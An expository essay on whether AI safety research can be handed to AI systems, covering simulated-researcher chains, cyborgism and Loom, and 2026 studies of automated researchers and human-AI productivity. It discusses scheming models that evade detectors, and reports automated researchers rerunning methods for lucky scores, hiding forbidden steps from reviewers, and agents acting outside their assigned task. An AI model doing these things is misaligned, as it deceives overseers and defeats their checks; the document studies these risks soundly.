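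Human employees can leak secrets, make mistakes or tamper with training data, so Clymer does not think keeping people in charge is always safer. He imagines replacing each human overseer with an AI agent and asks whether the agents would be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replace. He expects capability to be fairly easy to test, much as employers test job applicants. Trustworthiness is harder to test because the agents must keep behaving well after the tests end.

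### A minimum viable alignment researcher

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a less drastic kind of delegation, to an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"). Carlsmith uses the phrase for AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, which should be no harder and would speed up the remaining work. They might be able to build one even if they couldn't build a safe superintelligence unaided.

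An alignment MVP doesn't require a handover, because people could still evaluate its work. How well they could judge it depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Some resembles ordinary science, in which experiments settle many disputes. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, in which people can only think and argue, for example about whether a plan for making superintelligence safe makes sense. Human experts have a poor record of agreeing on such questions.

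Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's ability to judge the rest. For example, developers could train a model without any recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields can use it to reproduce those results. A method of oversight that works there might also work on questions whose answers nobody knows. He acknowledges that subjects like philosophy, which are the most like conceptual alignment research, provide fewer agreed answers to test against.

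Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate the output of one top researcher, whom he calls Bob. If people could trust the AI to act like Bob on problems they can't check, this would be a quick way to an alignment MVP. He calls it a very open question whether such training would work without access to Bob's thoughts, or with the amount of data available on a real researcher.

If no alignment MVP is possible, people could give up on building superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour. Emulation is the only form of enhancement Carlsmith knows of that isn't limited by the slowness of biology, and he suggests using AI to develop it. He thinks counting on this route would be unwise, because it would probably require slowing AI development significantly.

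### From three months to thirty years

Yudkowsky doubted that people could train an AI to give better answers than they can already recognise. In his example, Open Philanthropy in 2020 wants an AI to tell it whether its forecast of AGI around 2050 is groundless. If its judges always prefer essays that say the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks, an AI trained on their judgments will learn to write such essays.

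Clymer answered with a chain of simulated researchers. Developers would build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would build and check a simulation of him working for six months, which would build a one-year simulation, and so on up to several decades. Each simulation would work for only somewhat longer than its makers had seen it work, and a faithful simulation of Yudkowsky would watch for mistakes as carefully as he does.

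Going from three months to 30 years takes about seven doublings, since 3 × 2⁷ = 384 months, or 32 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each simulation keeps 95% of the fidelity of the one before. After seven steps, what remains is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

At 99% per step, about 93% remains. But a single percentage doesn't show which traits were lost. The lost 30% might be Yudkowsky's sense of humour or his objection to seizing power.

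Clymer replied that errors compound only if nobody corrects them. The simulations could form a group whose members fail in different ways and notice and repair one another's faults. He compared alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard one. He said he did not know whether the comparison holds in practice.

Some algebra shows how much repair could help. Let each step add an error *d*, and let the simulations then remove a share *c* of all the error that has built up. The error after the next step is

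eₙ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)(eₙ + *d*).

If *d* is 5 percentage points and nobody repairs anything, the error after seven steps is 35 points. This is slightly more than before because the losses now add up instead of multiplying. If the simulations remove half the error at each step, the error never exceeds 5 points. If they remove only a fifth, it reaches about 16 points after seven steps and eventually levels off at 20.

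The simulations can repair only the faults that they notice and want to fix. If one of the five points is a change in what they care about, the changed simulations have no reason to regard it as a fault, so it builds up unchecked to seven points after seven steps. Correction in Clymer's chain depends on the simulations' own judgment, which may itself have changed, whereas gravity pulls a ball back to the middle of a bowl wherever the ball is.

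Clymer offered this chain to show that safety could be preserved through several handovers in a row, but he didn't expect anyone to build it. He expects developers to train AI agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with some human feedback at the end, and the agents to then build their successors in much the same way. Those agents would not be copies of anyone, so people could not rely on a trusted original's past conduct as a reason to trust them.

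### When the first simulation is the problem

Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could start. He thought any AI able to play him convincingly would begin to reflect on itself and become dangerous, an argument similar to his one about the alien actress. Clymer agreed that this might happen by default. He said preventing it in the first simulations is most of the work left for human researchers, and hoped those simulations would then prevent it in their successors.

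The danger is scheming, in which a model pretends to behave well until it can make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Another participant asked what developers should do if they catch a simulation planning to work safely until it gets to build its successor. Training against such thoughts may remove them or teach the model to hide them, and the detector gives the same reading either way. Clymer suggested checking with a second detector that wasn't used in the training. This helps if the two detectors are independent, but if the second one finds a problem and developers adjust the training until it finds nothing, they can no longer rely on it either.

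Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) sets scheming aside and examines what else would have to go right. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems then wouldn't have to be perfect. He guesses that, given a lead of about a month, systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though he says it is unclear how the basin works or how hard it is to reach.

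Greenblatt also guesses that most of the difficulty is in safely matching top experts over any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending a month to a decade is easier. If so, the compounding calculation covers the smaller part of the risk. He would hand over to systems barely more capable than the job requires, because these are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They would still be fast enough, since people would probably need at least a few months to prepare for the handover, and it would matter little whether the AI ran 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

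An AI can also fail without scheming. In the discussion of Clymer's plan, one commenter imagined a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy. Her policies could be a disaster because she lacked a skill nobody had tested, even if her earlier kindness was sincere. Similarly, an AI could treat people better than any human does in familiar situations and still reason badly about a moral problem nobody has faced before.

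### Work that cannot be divided and results that nobody can judge

Clymer had suggested that ten copies with three months each could check whether a simulation was as good as Yudkowsky with six months. Wentworth objected that some work has to happen in order. If every experiment depends on the result of the last one, ten people can't finish six months of experiments in three. Copies working one after another would have to use notes to pass on everything they had learned, and he pointed to Ought's experiments as evidence that this goes badly.

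Wentworth's objection applies to dividing work among copies, not to speeding up a single copy. A researcher running at ten times normal speed gets through six months of thinking in 18 days, in the right order, though she still has to wait for experiments. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the estimate of 40,000 parallel researchers than to Clymer's figure of five years of work in six months.

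People may also fail to recognise good work. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), Clymer proposes grading how an AI reasons instead of what it concludes. Graders would check whether the AI learns from evidence and identifies important uncertainties on questions where the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then test the AI by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether it makes good forecasts and rediscovers the main findings in major fields.

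One commenter replied that the danger is subtly flawed research that looks good, and had found that catching a language model's mistakes in mathematics took longer than doing the work from scratch. Another argued that if machine learning could produce faithful simulations of people, alignment would already be "pretty much solved", because developers could make software copies of researchers. This is a serious problem for the argument from copies, because its second premise assumes that much of what the researchers are supposed to work on has already been solved.

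*Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that automated researchers would eventually have to produce a well-founded estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. Nobody can check such an estimate the way they would check a benchmark score. It might draw on far more studies than human researchers could ever produce, and if many of those studies share a hidden mistake, they will look like independent confirmations of one another.

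### Automated researchers in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers. Comparing two studies from that summer is more informative, because both relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, but got opposite results.

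Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the others.

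The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed. Raising a result from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap:

(70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues combined several tests into a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. For all ten faults, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

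Anthropic, whose staff co-wrote the study, reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the AI because its figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it. The difference in cost is more striking, at about $4 an hour for an automated researcher and $150 for a person. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

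The study's monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the AI reran an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, which human researchers sometimes do too. In eight cases it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. A faithful copy of an honest researcher would not do that, so even this low rate counts against treating the system as such a copy.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI usage, and access to the web. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

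The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers warned them of many of the flaws the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same flaws appeared. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

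These results fit Carlsmith's division of research. Opus 4.8 did well when it could tell from a number whether it was improving, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. Help with the first kind of work is still valuable, but people have to supply the judgment. The argument from copies is supposed to justify delegating that judgment too.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one link in Clymer's chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a standard index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet used some 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore correct many of a stronger one's visible faults. However, the score covers only ten known faults, and a scheming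 model would try to do well on it.

Clymer's reply about error correction depends on groups of copies keeping one another honest, and there is less reason for optimism about that. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. In July 2026, many AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test acted together outside their assigned task. Clymer wanted a varied group so that its members would fail in different ways, but copies of a single model are likely to share many faults.

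## Cyborgism: keeping the goals in the human and the extra thinking in the model

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous researcher called janus proposed a way to speed up alignment research without building automated researchers. Their post, *Cyborgism*, describes a person and a language model working as a single system, a cyborg, in which the person supplies the goals and the model the extra thinking. Connor Leahy coined the word, and others at Conjecture helped develop the ideas.

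Like Bostrom's augmentation, the plan starts with a person whose motives are acceptable and makes that person more capable. But the post doesn't cite Bostrom, and the only reference to *Superintelligence* comes from a reader discussing another of his terms. *Pantheon Interface*, a 2024 post about a tool from the same project, doesn't mention him either. Another reader placed cyborgism in the tradition of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in his 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems.

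### The case against research agents

OpenAI had recently published a plan for AI systems to do most alignment research under human oversight. Kees Dupuis and janus thought this was dangerous. To take over a researcher's job, a model has to pursue a goal, keep a long project on track, understand its own situation and avoid serious mistakes. The language models of early 2023 were poor at all of these. Anyone who fixed those weaknesses for safety research would also be giving AI the abilities it lacked to take power from humanity. The agents would be of little use until the fixes worked, so there might be very little time between the first really helpful agent and the first dangerous one.

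The same reasoning applies to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A good oracle has to divide a problem into parts and reason through many steps without getting lost, and an agent needs those abilities too.

They also thought that turning models into agents wasted the models' strengths. A base model, which companies train only to continue text, can continue a physics lecture, a forum argument or a ghost story in the style of almost any writer. janus calls base models "simulators" because they can imitate many characters but, on this view, have no goals of their own. Training on human feedback turns the model into an assistant with one character, which tends to answer similarly each time. A company that sells a chatbot needs this consistency because it has to worry about the worst answers, but a researcher looking for ideas cares more about the best ones and can throw away twenty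 bad paragraphs to get a good one.

The argument about danger was more persuasive when few people were building agents. Now that AI companies run automated researchers, a safety researcher who declines to build one delays their development very little. The argument about variety doesn't depend on what the companies do.

### Working with Loom

janus began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. The first continuation was usually far worse than what the model could produce with some luck, so janus kept pressing the retry button and waiting 15 seconds for another. Often several continuations seemed worth pursuing, and saving them all in linked documents soon became unmanageable. janus wrote a program that ran many copies of the game and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and later built Loom, an interface that stores every continuation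 in a branching tree.

A person using Loom writes an opening and asks the model for several continuations. She reads them, picks one, edits it if she wants to, and generates more from there. She can also go back to any earlier point and branch off. janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes more than 100, and rarely let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. The largest tree of continuations was about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300. janus typed very little, often only half a sentence or a single word, and steered the model mostly by choosing among its continuations.

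Suppose a researcher is thinking about a plan to switch off an AI if it misbehaves. She starts a story in which engineers test the off switch every Monday, and on the ninth Monday something odd happens. Loom gives her eight continuations. Three turn into horror, two ramble and one makes no sense. In another, a technician has disconnected the switch to save time. In the last, the AI has worked out the schedule and behaves well only on Mondays. She picks this last one, and the next eight continuations are about engineers trying to surprise the AI.

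Choosing one of eight continuations gives at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Two of those bits come from rejecting the six useless ones, which almost any reader would have done. Only the third bit, the choice between the careless technician and the deceptive AI, reflects what she in particular wants to explore.

Twenty successive choices supply up to 60 bits, enough to single out one path among about 10¹⁸. An idea the model would produce only once in a million attempts is about 20 bits away, so seven choices could be enough to reach it. This works only if at least one continuation at each step leads toward the idea and she can tell which one. If one continuation in ten contains what she needs, a batch of eight gives her a 57% chance of seeing it. If only one in a hundred does, her chance is 8%, and even a batch of 100 raises it only to 63%.

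Reading takes most of the time. At 240 words a minute, reading eight 100-word continuations takes more than three minutes, so doing this for every paragraph of a fifty-paragraph document would take nearly three hours. The post describes the core of cyborgism as reducing bandwidth limits between people and models. Shulman's objection to brain implants, that slow thinking holds people back more than a slow connection does, applies here too.

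janus used the method to explore new ways of framing alignment, to argue with simulated researchers and to generate imaginary comment sections for drafts. A collaborator would often suggest an idea, only for janus to reply that GPT had already come up with it weeks earlier. But janus admitted that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, because the model was too weak and the work was difficult. The main benefit was a better understanding of how language models behave. In 2020, for example, janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, two years before the technique became widely known. The intensive use lasted only about six months. This is one enthusiast's account, with nothing to compare it to, and the post concedes that much of its evidence is anecdotal.

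### Is the human the only one steering?

The central claim of *Cyborgism* is that the person stays in control because "the human is the only one steering". An agent has preferences that push its thinking in a consistent direction, but a base model only predicts the next text. The post argues that a base model would never make a less accurate prediction to bring about an outcome. If that is right, any consistent direction in the work must come from the person. A cyborg's model would need no values, unlike Christiano's helpers, which had to learn the overseer's.

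A sympathetic commenter thought the claim contained an important truth but was false if stated without conditions. Steering also happens inside the model as it writes each branch, and the characters it imitates can seem to pursue goals even if the model has none.

janus's own story illustrates this. While janus was still using AI Dungeon, a character interrupted a fight scene to explain how reality was woven in something called "Loom Space". janus had another character ask for more information, and one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the "Loom of Time", which described the kind of interface janus had been half imagining. janus believed this could not have happened without the many small selections that had shaped the story. But janus hadn't chosen to get a manual, or foreseen the story it would appear in, and called the nature of the control mysterious.

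The researcher contributes little of the information. If a 100-word continuation contains 300 bits of choices (an invented but plausible figure), the model supplies nearly all of them, and her choice of one continuation out of eight adds three. Most of the model's choices only affect the wording. But if all eight stories about the off switch assume that the AI cannot copy itself to another computer, she may follow the plot for an hour without realising that she never chose that assumption. She can correct it by typing, but only if she notices it. A single typed word chosen from 30,000 supplies up to 15 bits, as much as five selections among eight.

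Another commenter raised a similar concern about untuned models. Kees Dupuis and janus had argued that alignment researchers needn't worry about offensive output, since they have no public image to protect. The commenter replied that a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" has a false picture of the world, which is a reason to distrust its help on other subjects. A model's errors can influence a person's conclusions even if the model has no goals.

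The claim fails if the model has goals. A scheming model could offer eight continuations that all suited its purposes, so choosing among them would not protect the person. janus thinks heavy users make the best overseers because they know a model well enough to notice when it does something unexpected. That familiarity would probably help them catch clumsy interference, but it would help less with a model that had behaved consistently from the start.

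One commenter said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have joined. A defender agreed that this mattered and said the whole point was to find ways to keep the person fully in control. In the same discussion, someone worried that control might end up with the machine, or somewhere between the machine and the person. Another participant thought the combination was more likely to develop goals that neither part had started with. This participant still expected cyborgs to be easier to align than AI in many ways, because they change gradually and, without an AI agent inside, can't suddenly make themselves far more intelligent.

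Close integration also makes it harder to tell where a thought came from. A reader who had tried something similar said they stopped feeling any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. janus had experienced this too and designed interfaces to encourage it, reasoning that a good interface should be invisible. janus added that seeing many continuations at once usefully reminds the person that each is only one of many things the model might have written. The person loses that reminder if the interface is so seamless that they stop looking at the alternatives.

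### How the plan could fail

Kees Dupuis and janus acknowledged that cyborgism might simply not help enough. Commenters pointed to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that also explains why human checking would slow Shulman's emulations so much. If a model can do a share *p* of the work instantly, the whole job gets faster by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *p*).

One sceptic would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%, which by Amdahl's law would require the model to do a third of the work. The post replies that the real hope is for people to think in ways they couldn't before, which Amdahl's law doesn't measure.

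The project might also directly make AI more capable. The post compares this to improving a missile. Engineers can refine its shape and its launcher, but they gain much more accuracy by letting it steer itself, which starts to make it an agent. Trying to make a language model more useful creates the same temptation to let it act as an agent.

Loom records which continuations a person prefers, and developers could use those records to train a model to make the selections itself. The post proposes adapting a model to each user with such data, as a step toward a "neocortex prosthesis" that might eventually respond to the user's brain activity. A footnote warns that this could turn into ordinary capability research. A model that can predict the researcher's choices can also make them for her, which would weaken the safety argument because she stays in charge by making those choices herself.

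They worried most that other AI researchers would adopt the tools. They thought alignment research was wordier and more philosophical than capability research, so tools for thinking in words might help it more, but better thinking could help capability researchers too. They suggested making the tools awkward for newcomers and avoiding public demonstrations. If that wasn't enough, they would keep parts of the work secret or abandon it. They expected these barriers to be less effective the better the tools worked, because more people would want the tools.

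### Whether to release the tools

Early readers who wanted to try Loom found that the public version was old and hard to use and that the newer versions were mostly private. In a later exchange on the forum, a developer of similar tools argued for releasing them, saying that a cyborg tool only improves the connection between a person and an existing AI. An opponent replied that such tools would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent a disaster, and said the same about insights into AI and even ordinary chat assistants. The developer believed the knowledge would get out eventually, and the opponent agreed but thought any delay gave the world more time.

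The developer conceded that good tools let people experiment and make discoveries that can make AI more powerful. The developer's example was chain-of-thought reasoning, which people found by playing with models and which OpenAI later trained into its o1 model. janus had counted early knowledge of this technique among the benefits of cyborgism, so the clearest practical discovery that janus credits to this way of working ended up making AI more capable. Keeping Loom private probably wouldn't have prevented that, since janus says other heavy users of GPT-3 had noticed the technique too.

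### What came after

Participants in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers, worked on cyborgism in 2023. That May, Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous ukc10014 and Jozdien published *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction for newcomers. It distinguishes a cyborg, who continuously corrects the model's course, from a person consulting an oracle, who waits for a finished answer. It also warns that cyborgism might have a high "alignment tax", the extra burden of using a safer method, if people don't develop good ways of working.

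Access was another difficulty, because OpenAI offered the base model of GPT-4 only to a limited group of researchers. A commenter on *The Compleat Cybornaut* wondered whether OpenAI would allow its use with tools like Loom, which need more computing power than ordinary use. Anyone who wants to work with the strongest base models depends on companies that mostly sell assistants.

In July 2024 Kees Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon, in which the AI prompts the person instead of the reverse. The user types a stream of short thoughts, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. The user isn't expected to answer them, only to keep thinking. Pantheon makes the model adapt to the person, whereas Loom users have to adapt to the model.

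*Pantheon Interface* reports that base models ended up with a much smaller role than Kees Dupuis and Vanhanen had intended. Their prompts gave base models interesting personalities, but the characters collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" as soon as they encountered a user's own writing, which looked nothing like the prompts. Chat models now play the daemons, and the base model only suggests what the user might write next. This is a setback for the original argument, which relied on base models being more useful partners than chat models. That might still be true for a specialist who spends hours a day with Loom, but not for most people.

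The change also moved some of the selection from the person to the model. A default daemon generates a long list of possible comments and narrows it to one, favouring surprising comments to avoid repetition. One user who inspected the discarded comments thought many were better than the chosen ones, and the developers had often felt the same. They had also tried using an AI manager to select which daemon would comment, but it kept selecting the same few daemons, so they made the choice random. The user still supplies the topic and the conclusions, but a tuned model selects the questions. Kees Dupuis and Vanhanen considered the risks of releasing the code, judged them fairly minimal and made it open source.

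The agenda has since broadened. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* tag now also covers Abram Demski's *LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?* (2024) and several posts by the researcher Sahil. These include the start of a series called *Live Theory* and *Live Machinery*, which presents a philosophy of interface design for "wholesome AI futures". More recent additions include *Live Conversational Threads*, about a tool for conversations between people.

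Automated researchers now make choices that cyborgism reserved for people. Anthropic's agents choose among many ideas, much as janus did with Loom, but they use a score. Open-ended research has no such score, and agents have done badly at it, so there is still a good case for having a person make the choices there.

Kees Dupuis now works on groups instead of individuals. He and Vanhanen founded Mosaic Labs. According to his LessWrong profile, they are developing Nexus there, a discussion platform meant to help groups reason better.

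## What has been measured of people doing research and programming with AI

Cyborgism assumes that a person and a model together can do better than the model alone. If they can't, keeping a person in charge makes the work slower or worse, and less careful rivals may get ahead. Chess players faced the question of whether a person can improve on a machine's work long before AI researchers did.

### Chess teams

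In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

A 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to how well they had directed the computers to examine the right positions deeply.

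So people still added something to a chess program's play eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion. There is no agreed date for when this stopped being true, but by the late 2010s the best programs were so strong that a person who overruled one usually made the move worse. Correspondence chess allows players to use computers, and nearly all games at the top level now end in draws.

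In chess, unlike research, the rules define winning, so a program doesn't need a human partner to supply its goal. In cyborgism, supplying the goals is the person's main job, so she might be worth keeping on a research team even after she stops improving its results. The team would then be at a disadvantage against one without her.

### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

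An invented example shows how both results can be true. A person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 80. When they work together, she overrules the AI 20 times, correcting six of its mistakes and changing 14 of its right answers to wrong ones. Their score is 72, 12 more than hers alone and eight fewer than the AI's. To improve on the AI's score, she has to correct more answers than she spoils, which gets harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

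The 2024 analysis similarly found that teams of people and AI gained when the person was better than the AI alone and lost when the AI was better. The teams did worse at making decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, and significantly better at creating content.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Better models haven't closed this gap, though the plausible ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the results don't show that it has widened.

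Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That is encouraging for cyborgism, which divides work this way, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments differed in many other respects. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

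Results vary widely around the average. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, for instance, people using an unreliable assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did alone. Most of the experiments also measure a single task over a short time, so they are weak evidence about research projects that last months.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks from their normal work, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or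 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, and the developer thought it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

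METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower, and by an estimated 4% for the new ones, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect.

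METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

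People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the current estimates too.

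### A company that set out to double its output

Trials on single tasks can't show what happens when a whole organization speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

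The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise was common to all developers and may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. Using two stricter methods, they estimated that adopting AI raised output by only 14% to 18% on average, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level.

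The gain was about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022. In older parts it was 12%, which could be due to chance. METR's first trial also involved mature projects, which may help explain why its participants slowed down.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

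The number of changes with no human reviewer has grown more than their percentage has, because the company now makes more changes overall. For every 100 changes it used to make, about 11 had no human reviewer. It now makes 310, and about 99 have none, which is nine times as many.

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. So there was no sudden drop in quality, though these measures would miss a problem that surfaces a year later. He and colleagues treat the productivity gain as an upper bound, because this company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending. They also measured how many changes developers made, but not how useful the changes were.

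### What the AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience than anyone of doing AI research with AI. All the figures they publish about it are their own.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work in mid-August. Agents often completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but in over half of those successes a person had to intervene at least once. An AI program judged which tasks had succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

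Anthropic rates its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, so the result can still depend on the person having asked for the right thing. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

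People still contribute judgment, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a rough test of it. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then had models suggest what to do instead. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who could tell the two kinds of moment apart would do better with the model than either would alone, but researchers often can't tell until later.

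The companies' figures are also smaller when they measure research more directly. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March, its researchers guessed that AI let them produce four times as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

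### How the human share limits speed

Amdahl's law, which commenters raised against cyborgism, also explains how code can pile up so much faster than research advances. Its simplest form assumes that AI does its part instantly. If people must still do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks, and people spend two of them choosing experiments and judging the results. If AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it could be at most five times faster.

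| Human share of the work | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the human share is 20%, raising the AI's speedup from 10 to 100 times makes the project only a third faster. A rival that removed the people would get the full tenfold gain. Human-led schemes therefore fall further behind as models improve, unless the human share keeps shrinking. The problem is especially severe for cyborgism, in which a person reads several continuations before choosing each paragraph. Christiano's loop avoids much of it by training a model to imitate the overseer, though the model may imitate her imperfectly.

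Defenders of human-led work can point to Anthropic's argument that even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, each person could direct far more research than before by spending most of their time on that choice. Anthropic estimates that it now makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. On the figures above, a 5% share allows up to a twentyfold speedup. Skilled people may also need less time to direct the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and that Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew the subject better.

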